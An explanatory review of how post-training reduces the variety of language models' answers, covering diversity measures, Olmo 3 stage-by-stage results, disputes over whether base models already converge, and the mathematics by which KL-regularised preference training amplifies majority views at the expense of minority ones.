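# Reduced output diversity in aligned language models: effects on synthetic data, simulated surveys and minority viewpoints

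## What is output diversity, and who depends on it?

Output diversity is how much a language model's answers differ in content when someone repeats the same or a similar request. Training a language model to be a helpful and safe assistant tends to make those answers more alike. This matters most when people use a model's answers in place of answers from a population, whether to train other models, to simulate survey responses, or to learn what people think about a disputed question.

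In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) put 96 requests of the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." to 105 language models, eight times each and each time in a fresh conversation. Oak made up 95% of the answers to the tree request, although any of hundreds of familiar trees would have been correct. "Pick a word" allows any English word, yet 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Oak led just as strongly when Parikh dropped the one-word limit, so the limit did not cause the pattern. These figures pool many models, but a single model can also repeat an answer that is unusual among models. When asked for a cheese, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gave one such answer, gouda, in all eight runs.

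### Answers as draws from a distribution

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, and each answer is a random draw from that distribution. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets this out formally. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

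P(token v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

A program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A text with a high probability is typical but not necessarily correct, as Aboulalaâ stresses.

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draws are. At T = 1 the program uses the model's own probabilities. Lower values favour likely tokens, and near zero the program picks only the most likely one. Higher values give unlikely tokens more of a chance. Users often cannot raise the temperature to get less repetitive answers. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models do not support the setting and that DeepSeek's reasoning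 model accepts it without effect. When Parikh requested temperature 0, the answers of 47 of the 105 models varied as much as before.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, so it continues a prompt and won't necessarily answer a question. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation starts with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base model, replies with two sentences that name Bush and give the dates of his two terms.

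Post-training is everything that happens between those two replies, and it usually has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model still predicts text, but the text now consists of requests paired with good answers.

Preference training comes next and uses comparisons between answers. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two answers is better, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those judgements as a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but learns directly from the pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. Both methods normally include a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from their starting values. The weight of this penalty is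 β, and a larger β means less change.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes one such recipe, in which a rule-based verifier replaces the reward model. This method suits mathematics and programming, where a program can test whether an answer is right.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the developers published the model and the data from every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the base model first learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Post-training used far less data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report that the smaller reasoning version was trained on about 2.3 million example answers, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Two other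 language models wrote all the example answers, so this stage already depends on how varied those models' outputs were. From here on, "aligned model" means any model that has been through post-training.

### What counts as a loss of variety

Researchers usually call this narrowing mode collapse. The mode of a distribution is its most common value, and in mode collapse a model's answers concentrate on a few common ones although many others would be just as good. The term came from work on image generators, and Rios-Sialer (2026) notes in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that people apply it rather loosely to language models. It is easily confused with model collapse, in which each new model learns from text that earlier models wrote and rare material gradually disappears. Mode collapse can occur in a single model that was never trained on another model's text.

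Variety of wording is also separate from variety of content, and the two can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues found that aligned models used varied vocabulary and phrasing to express the same meaning. A measure that mixes the two can therefore be misleading. In a pilot, Parikh compared models' free-form answers using an automatic measure of textual distance, and ernie-4.5 ranked as the most original. Its high score turned out to come from wordiness and formatting. When answers were limited to one word, ernie-4.5 fell into the more conventional half of the models, and every answer it gave was also given by at least one other model.

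Variety can also exist within a single answer or between answers. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, distinguishes a single response that covers several perspectives from a set of responses that differ from one another, and observes that current models lean towards the first. A balanced overview of three positions may be what a reader wants, but a hundred copies of it have no variety between them, so they can't give a researcher the responses of a hundred different people.

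Low output diversity is not a problem for many purposes. A single user with a single question mostly needs one good answer. Someone who wants a tree to draw loses nothing when the model suggests an oak. Dhingra points out that when a question has only one answer, such as "What is the capital of France?", variation is error. A model should also consistently avoid dangerous medical advice, however a user phrases the request.

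Someone who needs a sample, rather than a single answer, needs the frequencies to be right. Suppose a model stands in for a population in which one person in ten holds some minority view, and the model states the majority view every time. Each answer is plausible on its own, but together they leave out the tail, meaning the rare answers, topics or views in a distribution. Rare cases can matter out of proportion to their number. Rios-Sialer's examples are driving situations that determine whether an autonomous vehicle is safe and uncommon patterns that expose security flaws.

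### Four measures

**Mean pairwise cosine similarity** is the easiest measure to apply to long answers because it needs no categories. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists a and b is a·b / (|a| |b|). It equals 1 when the directions coincide and is near 0 for unrelated texts. The measure is the average over all pairs, and some papers report one minus this value as a distance. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended questions (ones with many reasonable answers). The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

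A high similarity score doesn't necessarily mean near-total repetition, because embeddings also reflect the topic and format that answers to the same question share. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them passed 0.8. The pairs from Jiang and colleagues passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of their repetition was real. A similarity score is therefore hard to interpret without a comparison, such as people's answers to the same question or the base model's answers.

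**The effective number of answers** starts from categories. An analyst sorts the answers into kinds, takes the share p of each kind and computes the entropy H = −Σ p ln p. The effective number is e^H. If K kinds are equally common, it equals K; if one kind has all the answers, it equals 1. Suppose three views are held by 60%, 30% and 10% of a population. Then

H = 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.898

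and the effective number is e^0.898, or about 2.45. The population is as varied as one with 2.45 equally common views. If each view is a single token and someone halves the temperature from 1 to 0.5, every probability is squared and rescaled. The shares become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and the effective number falls to 1.81.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, take this measure from ecology, where it is called Hill–Shannon diversity. They prefer it to plain entropy because a model with twice the score is, in a usable sense, twice as diverse. They also warn that taking the same number of samples from two models underestimates the diversity of the more varied model by more, because rare answers take many samples to appear.

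Parikh used the effective number to compare models with people. On 14 everyday categories, it was 2.2 for the models, with each model given one vote, and 8.9 for the people. The comparison is rough because the people were American undergraduates from around 2004 who listed as many examples as they could, and only their first example was counted. A broader population would probably have given more varied answers.

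Measured diversity depends on how the analyst counts. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 models to the request "Write a metaphor about time", and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. The effective number of comparisons was still 6.23, largely because 132 answers gave several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, it was 1.86.

**Coverage of categories** is the share of the categories on some list that appear at least once in a set of answers. It is close to what *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) treats as the most elementary measure, a simple count of categories. Coverage ignores how common each view is, which makes it a good test of whether a minority view appears at all. In the example above, ten draws from the original population include the 10% view with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. After the temperature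 change the chance is about 20%, although the view still exists in the distribution. (Wright and colleagues use "coverage" for something else: how completely a sample has revealed the distribution behind it.)

**The variance ratio** applies to numerical answers, such as ratings on a scale. It is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers, so a value below 1 means the simulated answers vary too little. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) compares simulated and real chief financial officers who rated their optimism in 93 quarterly surveys. Within a quarter, the average standard deviation was 12.3 for the simulated officers and 16.5 for the real ones, and the ratio averaged 0.75. Some studies instead compare variances, which square the standard deviations, so a ratio of 0.75 becomes 0.56.

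The result depends on where one measures the spread. Pooled over individual answers, the standard deviations in the same study were 16.2 and 17.6, a ratio of 0.92. The simulated average varied more from quarter to quarter, which increased the pooled spread and partly hid the lower disagreement within each quarter. Even when the ratio is exactly 1, the two sets may have no answers in common. Suppose that on a five-point scale, 75% of people choose 3 and the rest split evenly between 1 and 5, while half the simulated answers are 2 and half are 4. Both sets have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.

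### Three uses that need a sample

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists synthetic data, social simulation and pluralism among the applications that mode collapse limits. Synthetic data is text that a model writes and developers then use to train a model, like the example answers for Olmo 3. The new model can learn only from the variety in that text. In social simulation, a researcher gives a model a persona, a description of a person by traits such as age, region and party, and has it answer a survey as that person. A set of these simulated respondents is called a silicon sample. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) traces the term to Argyle and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 such descriptions and compared its answers with an American election survey. Pluralism matters when people ask a model about a contested question and take the reply as their picture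 of the debate. Wright and colleagues note that search engines now put AI-written overviews first. These readers depend on the model's default view, the position it expresses when the prompt asks for none. Readers who want another position depend on the model's steerability, its ability to express a requested view faithfully.

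## How much variety do models lose in post-training, and at which stage?

In Olmo 3, post-training removed roughly two thirds of the variety in the base model's answers. Most of that loss came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before preference training. How much variety each stage removes depends on the training data, and researchers still disagree about whether fine-tuning creates the narrowing or only exposes a preference the base model already had.

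### Stage by stage in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints (saved copies) of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One is the base model. Three are from the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and three are from the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The other six, called RL-Zero, were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

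The 15 tasks included summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions about values. Most tasks had about 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times. The main measure was one minus the mean pairwise cosine similarity, so a higher number means more variety in meaning. Karouzos and colleagues compared only the final answers, without the written reasoning. The base model averaged 0.32, and the finished Think and Instruct models averaged 0.12 and 0.11.

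The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. PRISM is one of two sets of prompts that test whether a model imposes a single perspective on contested topics.

| Line and tasks | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, all 15 tasks | none | none | −7 | 93% |
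| Think, PRISM only | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22% |
| Instruct, PRISM only | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22% |

Instruct, for which the figure is 38%, was fine-tuned from the Think model after SFT rather than from the base model. That Think model had already lost 62% of its variety, and training on another 2.2 million examples brought some of it back. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the sources of the examples, since two models wrote the answers for Think while the Instruct data came from a wider mix. Their explanation is plausible, but the two lines also differ in their starting point and in the kind of answer they teach, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of sources. The wider mix also didn't help much in the end, because Instruct entered DPO with more variety than Think and came out with slightly less.

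The RL-Zero models, which skip the first two stages, kept 93% of the base model's diversity partly because they had changed so little, which weakens the case for skipping those stages. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they got between 50% and 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. Diversity also varied somewhat with the kind of reward. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and models rewarded for working code kept 88%.

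The stories had the largest gap between variety of wording and variety of meaning. A measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

PRISM is the most relevant task for studying public disagreement. Diversity fell from 0.41 to 0.09 in both lines, with most of the drop occurring during SFT. Karouzos and colleagues also used a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers implied or contradicted each other. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95, where a score above 1 means that contradiction outweighs implication. So Think's answers sounded alike but still contradicted each other at times, and it's unclear whether they took different positions or were just inconsistent. None of these measures shows which views disappeared.

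The researchers tested whether the written reasoning itself makes answers more alike by having the Think models skip it. Diversity on PRISM barely changed, from 0.091 to 0.102. They conclude that variety did not return on any task, but in their own results the diversity of Reddit post summaries doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse. An AI judge preferred 38% of Think's summaries to the reference summaries when the model used reasoning, and 13% when it did not, so much of the recovered variety may have consisted of bad summaries.

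### How much of the loss is just fewer mistakes?

The same doubt applies to the base model. Sixteen attempts at a problem that produce ten different wrong answers are varied, and nobody misses that variety when it goes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore looked separately at tasks where a program can check the answer. They computed diversity once over all 16 answers (D_all) and once over the correct ones alone (D_correct). If post-training only removed mistakes, D_correct would stay where it was. The share of the loss that is real narrowing is then

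(fall in D_correct) / (fall in D_all)

On IFEval, where requests come with checkable rules about format, the Instruct model's D_all fell from 0.349 to 0.154 and its D_correct from 0.333 to 0.155. The drop in D_correct was 91% of the drop in D_all (0.178 / 0.195), and for Think it was 95%, so nearly all of the lost variety was among acceptable answers. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, Instruct's D_all fell from 0.291 to 0.069 and its D_correct from 0.196 to 0.058. The corresponding shares were 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think.

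The text of the paper gives other percentages, 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. The IFEval figure makes little difference, but the MBPP figure would reverse the conclusion for that test. It is probably a mix-up, because 38% is almost exactly the share of the MBPP loss that comes from removing *wrong* answers. Real narrowing accounted for only about a tenth of the loss on HumanEval, another programming test, and for 60% to 71% on the three mathematics tasks.

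These shares are rough because D_correct can be calculated only for prompts with at least two correct answers. The base model often had fewer, so its average covers a smaller and probably easier set of problems than the aligned models' average.

A real loss of variety can still do little harm. On GSM8K, taking the most frequent of 16 answers raises the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. Think gains only 0.4 percentage points because its 16 answers are nearly the same, but it starts at 93%, so it is still clearly the better choice for a student with one problem to solve.

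Counting only good answers can reverse the ranking. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula et al., 2025, cited by Karouzos and colleagues) found that preference-tuned models had higher diversity among high-quality outputs. Whether this conflicts with the fall in D_correct depends largely on what each measure counts. Suppose that 4 of a base model's 16 answers are usable and all 4 are different, while all 16 of an aligned model's answers are usable and contain 6 different ideas. The base model's good answers differ more from one another on average, but the aligned model has produced more good ideas.

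This reasoning is hard to apply to contested questions, where no program can check which answers are good. An AI judge preferred the finished Think model to the base model in 94% of comparisons on PRISM, so some of the base model's variety there was surely poor writing. But automatic judges are least reliable on this kind of question. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions and compared them with scores from reward models and AI judges. Agreement dropped when the answers were of similar quality and when the human raters disagreed. A quality filter built on such scores could easily discard a good answer that only some people like.

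### Was the favourite answer there from the start?

The Olmo 3 results show when variety disappears, but not where the answer that remains comes from. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that it comes from the base model. In their view, a model becomes more likely to give certain answers while it learns to predict text, and post-training reveals and amplifies this tendency.

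Fortier and colleagues began with four models from the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families and 100 open-ended questions from Jiang and colleagues. The average similarity between a model's answers to the same question was already 0.71 to 0.81 after SFT, and it was 0.81 to 0.84 at the end of post-training. They call the later increase modest. In the two Tülu models, however, DPO removed about a third of the spread that SFT had left, much as it did in the Instruct line of Olmo 3. They left base models out of this comparison because those models need special prompts to answer at all. The high similarity after SFT could therefore come from SFT or already have been present in the base models.

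To control what the model saw in fine-tuning, researchers trained a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general example answers plus 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a ...". None of the 30 concerned the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the comparisons that later proved most common. The model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. On average, the most common comparison for a topic made up 39% of the answers. The model usually compared time to a river and doubt to a shadow, although no example had taught it either comparison.

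In the next round, Fortier and colleagues added a single metaphor per topic to the training examples. When they added the metaphor that the model already used most often, its average share of answers rose from 39% to 69%. When they added the sixth most common one, it ended up in between 1% and 12% of answers. They also tried food metaphors, such as "time is a sandwich" and "nostalgia is a cupcake". After one exposure the model never used any of these, and it still called time a river in 48% of its answers.

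They conclude from this that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but cannot introduce one. Their own follow-up shows that "cannot" is too strong, because the model started to use the sandwich metaphor when it appeared five to seven times in the training examples. Fortier and colleagues reply that many convergent answers never appear in the fine-tuning data, which is fair for those answers. But Think's fine-tuning data held 2.3 million examples from two models, and any habit those models shared could have appeared far more than seven times. The experiment shows that a model can converge on an answer that is absent from its fine-tuning data, but not how often fine-tuning data supplies the answer in practice.

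Their last test used no fine-tuning. They gave three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B, the opening of a sentence such as "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and the completions were varied. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the opening, as an assistant might, Llama called time a river in 87% of its answers and Olmo called it a thief in 85%. Answers on other topics converged less, and the most common comparison for nostalgia never exceeded 31%.

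A base model can therefore behave like an aligned one without any post-training, or quite differently, depending on the prompt. When the prompt first listed three well-worn metaphors, 99% of Llama's answers about time compared it to a river or a thief. When the three examples were less conventional, that share dropped to 29%, and the other answers contained 26 different comparisons. This dependence on the prompt is hard to reconcile with the idea that the base model had already converged.

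Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found the same with much larger samples. (West is an author of both papers, so they aren't fully independent.) They gave OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 fifteen random-choice tasks, such as picking a digit or rolling a die. For each task they started the model's reply in 100 different ways, from a playful drum roll to a formal "According to my calculations, the number is", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening. In the base model, the answers depended heavily on the opening, with one favouring 7 and another favouring 1. After SFT, every opening led to nearly the same distribution, which closely resembled one that some opening had already produced in the base model. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly moved more probability onto the answers that were already common.

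The resemblance is a little less impressive than it sounds, because Samanta and colleagues already knew the result when they searched 100 candidates for the closest match. The method also worked less well when there were many possible answers. For numbers from 1 to 500, the probability did not concentrate as they had expected, and for colours and one-word time metaphors, their openings did not produce a match in the base model.

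The studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A base model contains many distributions of answers, and the prompt determines which one it uses. SFT makes one of them the default for nearly every prompt. Fortier and colleagues are right that this default often existed before SFT, but a user who repeats a request still gets far less variety afterwards, as Karouzos and colleagues conclude. A researcher who needs a sample of opinion loses that variety whichever stage the default came from. The origin matters more to a developer, since more varied fine-tuning data may do little to change a preference that the model learned from ordinary text.

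### Do different models converge on the same answers?

If favourite answers come from ordinary text, models from different companies should share many of them, because they learn from much of the same text. Asking several models would then add little variety. Jiang and colleagues examined this with 25 models and called the result an "Artificial Hivemind". Answers from two different models to the same open-ended question had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, used several identical phrases to describe iPhone cases. The 50 most similar answers to each question came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if every model had its own style and ideas.

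Schaeffer and colleagues objected to the baseline that Jiang and colleagues used. Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with those of randomly paired answers to different questions, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher than that, so Schaeffer and colleagues used a more demanding baseline, pairs of answers that give different ideas in response to the same question.

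This comparison uses answers from 43 models, which Jiang and colleagues supplied. In one version, a clustering program grouped the answers by their embeddings, and pairs from different groups counted as different ideas. In the other, Claude Fable 5 labelled the main idea of each answer. Among pairs with different ideas, 32% had a similarity above 0.8 in the first version and 20% in the second, compared with 61% of all pairs of answers to the same question, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. A substantial effect therefore remains.

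The demanding comparison may underestimate the remaining effect because all the answers in it came from language models. If models share a way of writing, two different ideas will look more alike than they would if people had written them.

The count of eight models is also hard to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that about 22 of the 25 models would appear among the 50 answers if a model's identity made no difference. Eight is closer to complete separation of the models than to complete mixing, but nobody knows how many would appear if the answers came from 25 varied writers.

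The two groups also disagree about the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues plotted 1,250 metaphors about time and described two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Among the answers from the 43 older models, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 80.5% of answers from newer models. One metaphor dominated and many others were rare, but there was no second cluster. This corrects the description but hardly weakens the worry about reduced diversity, and neither group disputes that the river dominates. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes two visually prominent regions in a two-dimensional plot and presents the random pairs only as a reference for the scale.

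However, individual models repeated themselves more on time than on any of the other eleven topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. The rare metaphors also appear without any special request, so a differently worded prompt might elicit them more often.

The dispute lacks a good sample of human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a hundred people asked for a metaphor for time might well repeat one another too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use the responses because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Parikh's comparison of people with models helps somewhat, but it covers one-word answers rather than metaphors.

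Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of the convergence open. Metaphor experiments by Fortier and colleagues suggest that base models don't fully explain it. With the assistant-style opening, all three of their base models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge, so some agreement precedes post-training. But the Olmo 3 base model most often called time a thief, while the printed examples from post-trained Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models, one for each of four models at each of three stages, all call it a river. Twelve examples are thin evidence, and the prompts differed from those in the base-model test. Still, the results suggest that post-training can change which of a base model's tendencies dominates, and can make models with different initial tendencies converge.

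## Why does preference training favour the most common answer?

Preference training amplifies small differences in reward, so an answer that only a slight majority of raters prefer can become the one the model gives almost every time. Raters also seem to like familiar text, which further favours answers that were already common before this training. Both effects follow from the objective developers choose, and would occur even if the training worked perfectly.

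### The objective and its best solution

In both RLHF and DPO, developers look for the model π that, for a prompt x, maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is an answer from π, r(x, y) is the reward for that answer, and E is the average over π's answers. The reference model, π_ref, is the model before preference training, which in practice is usually the model after SFT, though theoretical work often uses the base model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over π's answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as π moves probability to answers that are rare in π_ref.

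Without the KL penalty, training pushes the model to give only the answer with the highest reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that this would happen even if training explored all possible answers perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of an answer that 51% of raters prefer to the alternative. Its reward is only slightly higher, but a model that maximises reward alone gives that answer every time.

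With the penalty, the best solution is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one solves this for π_ref and puts the result into the objective, the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and the divergence in it reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*.

Z(x) cancels out when one compares two answers to the same prompt:

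π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] × exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

The rewards r₁ and r₂ come from raters' comparisons. RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the odds of raters preferring y₁ to y₂ are exp(r₁ − r₂). The optimum therefore multiplies the reference model's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β, which is the tenth power if β is 0.1. Only the ratio r/β matters, so the same β can have different effects in two studies that scale their rewards differently.

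### Raters prefer familiar text

Zhang and colleagues argue that narrowing begins with the raters. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have seen before and tend to judge easily processed text as truer and better. Raters might therefore favour conventional answers, a tendency that Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias. They use the base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical an answer is, and write the reward as

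r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

plus a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels out. r_true is the answer's real usefulness, and α is the strength of the bias. In the formula for the optimum, the bias contributes a factor of exp(α log π_ref / β), which equals π_ref raised to the power α/β. This combines with the π_ref already there:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

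The 1 in γ comes from the KL penalty. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) splits this penalty into two parts, one that encourages variety and one that favours answers that are likely under the reference model. The second part acts like a typicality reward with weight β. The raters' bias adds α to this weight, and dividing the total by β gives γ = (β + α)/β = 1 + α/β.

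If several answers are equally useful, r_true drops out and only the power γ remains. The table applies this power to a base model that expresses three equally good views 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The values of γ are illustrative; γ = 2 means that α equals β, and γ = 4 means that α is three times β.

| γ | View A | View B | View C | Effective number of views | Chance that ten answers include C |
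|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2.45 | 65% |
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 1.81 | 20% |
| 4 | 94% | 6% | 0.07% | 1.26 | 0.7% |

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, then checked whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 when they measured typicality with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. Each additional standard deviation of typicality multiplied an answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness score by 1.42 to 1.47. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49.

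This is good evidence that typical answers score higher, but less clear evidence of a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and clearer writing may also be more probable, so part of α could reflect real differences in quality.

These estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of n tokens, the exponent becomes 1 + α/(nβ). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, that is 6.7 for a one-token answer but only about 1.06 for a 100-token answer. Even an exponent of 1.06 can matter, because the probabilities of long texts differ by many orders of magnitude. If answers expressing a common view are one standard deviation more typical than answers expressing a rare one, then at β = 0.1 the optimum raises the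 factor of 1.42 to the tenth power, so the odds in favour of the common view grow about 33-fold, whatever the length of the answers.

Zhang and colleagues then examined four more preference datasets with five base models. The preferred answer was also the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This comparison is weaker because it did not control for correctness, and in one of the datasets the judgements came from GPT-4 rather than people.

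Reward models might also favour familiar answers even if human raters had no typicality bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward scores correlate with how closely an answer matches the style of particular model families. These families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, wrote many of the answers in widely used preference datasets. A reward model trained on such data may give extra credit for these styles, which would favour some common answers.

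### Slight majorities become large ones

Preference training can narrow answers even when raters don't favour familiar ones. If two answers express opposing views and 55% of raters prefer the one for view A, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. If the reference model gives both views equally often, the optimal model under a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1 favours A by odds of exp(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4 to 1, so A appears in 88% of answers. At β = 0.05, it appears in 98%.

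The result also depends on how often the reference model expresses A. The table gives the share of answers that express A at the optimum, with a 55% majority in every case.

| Share of A in the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 45% | 86% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 90% | 92% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

Xiao and colleagues show that the optimal model under a KL penalty reproduces raters' preferences in general only if the penalty's weight, β, is 1 and the reference model gives all valid answers equal probability, which no real language model does. They call the extreme case, in which a minority preference practically disappears, preference collapse. A more accurate reward model would not prevent it, because their result already assumes a reward model that represents the raters perfectly. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same mathematical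 family doesn't remove the bias either.

Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B to see how uneven reference models are in practice. The reference model usually gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length explains part of this, since every extra token makes a text less probable. The comparison is also between individual texts, and a common view can appear in thousands of wordings that are each improbable. Lopsided probabilities for two texts therefore don't imply equally lopsided probabilities for the views they express.

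Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty causes the problem or partly corrects it. Xiao and colleagues blame the penalty because it preserves the reference model's biases. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the maximisation of average reward and argues that the penalty counteracts it. The table is consistent with both. A weaker penalty amplifies the majority answer, while a very strong one returns the model to the reference model's answer distribution. No single β gives 55% on every question, because the reference model's bias differs between questions.

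Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested the effect of a one-sided training signal. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, in which each option reflected one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism, and trained models to favour one side. In some RLHF runs, they reversed the preferred answer on 25% or 45% of the training questions to imitate disagreement. Across their set-ups, the favoured side became increasingly dominant in the models' default answers, including on topics absent from training. The reversed labels only roughly imitate a divided public, because each question still had a single preferred answer, whereas real raters disagree about the same question.

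A single reward also cannot show whether a 55% majority for A means that everyone leans slightly towards A or that two groups hold strong and opposite views. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much each group contributes. They also prove a lower bound on how poorly one reward serves a group, which is larger when the group's preferences are more distinctive and its weight is smaller. They call this an impossibility result, but the bound can be small when groups mostly agree.

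Chakraborty and colleagues used film reviews to create a majority that wanted positive text and had little interest in length, and a minority that wanted concise text and had no interest in tone. A short positive review would have satisfied both groups, but the trained model produced highly positive text that did not meet the minority's preference for conciseness. Minority preferences can therefore be lost even when meeting them would barely affect the majority.

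### Would better optimisation help?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, under common settings, the optimal output distribution has a single peak. In those settings, a better training algorithm would bring the model closer to mode collapse rather than prevent it.

The KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model depends on the order in which they are compared. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum can have one peak or several with either order, whether reverse KL, the usual choice, or forward KL. The strength of the penalty, the differences in reward and the reference model's probabilities matter more than the order. Many researchers had attributed the loss of diversity to reverse KL because they expected it to produce one peak and forward KL to cover several.

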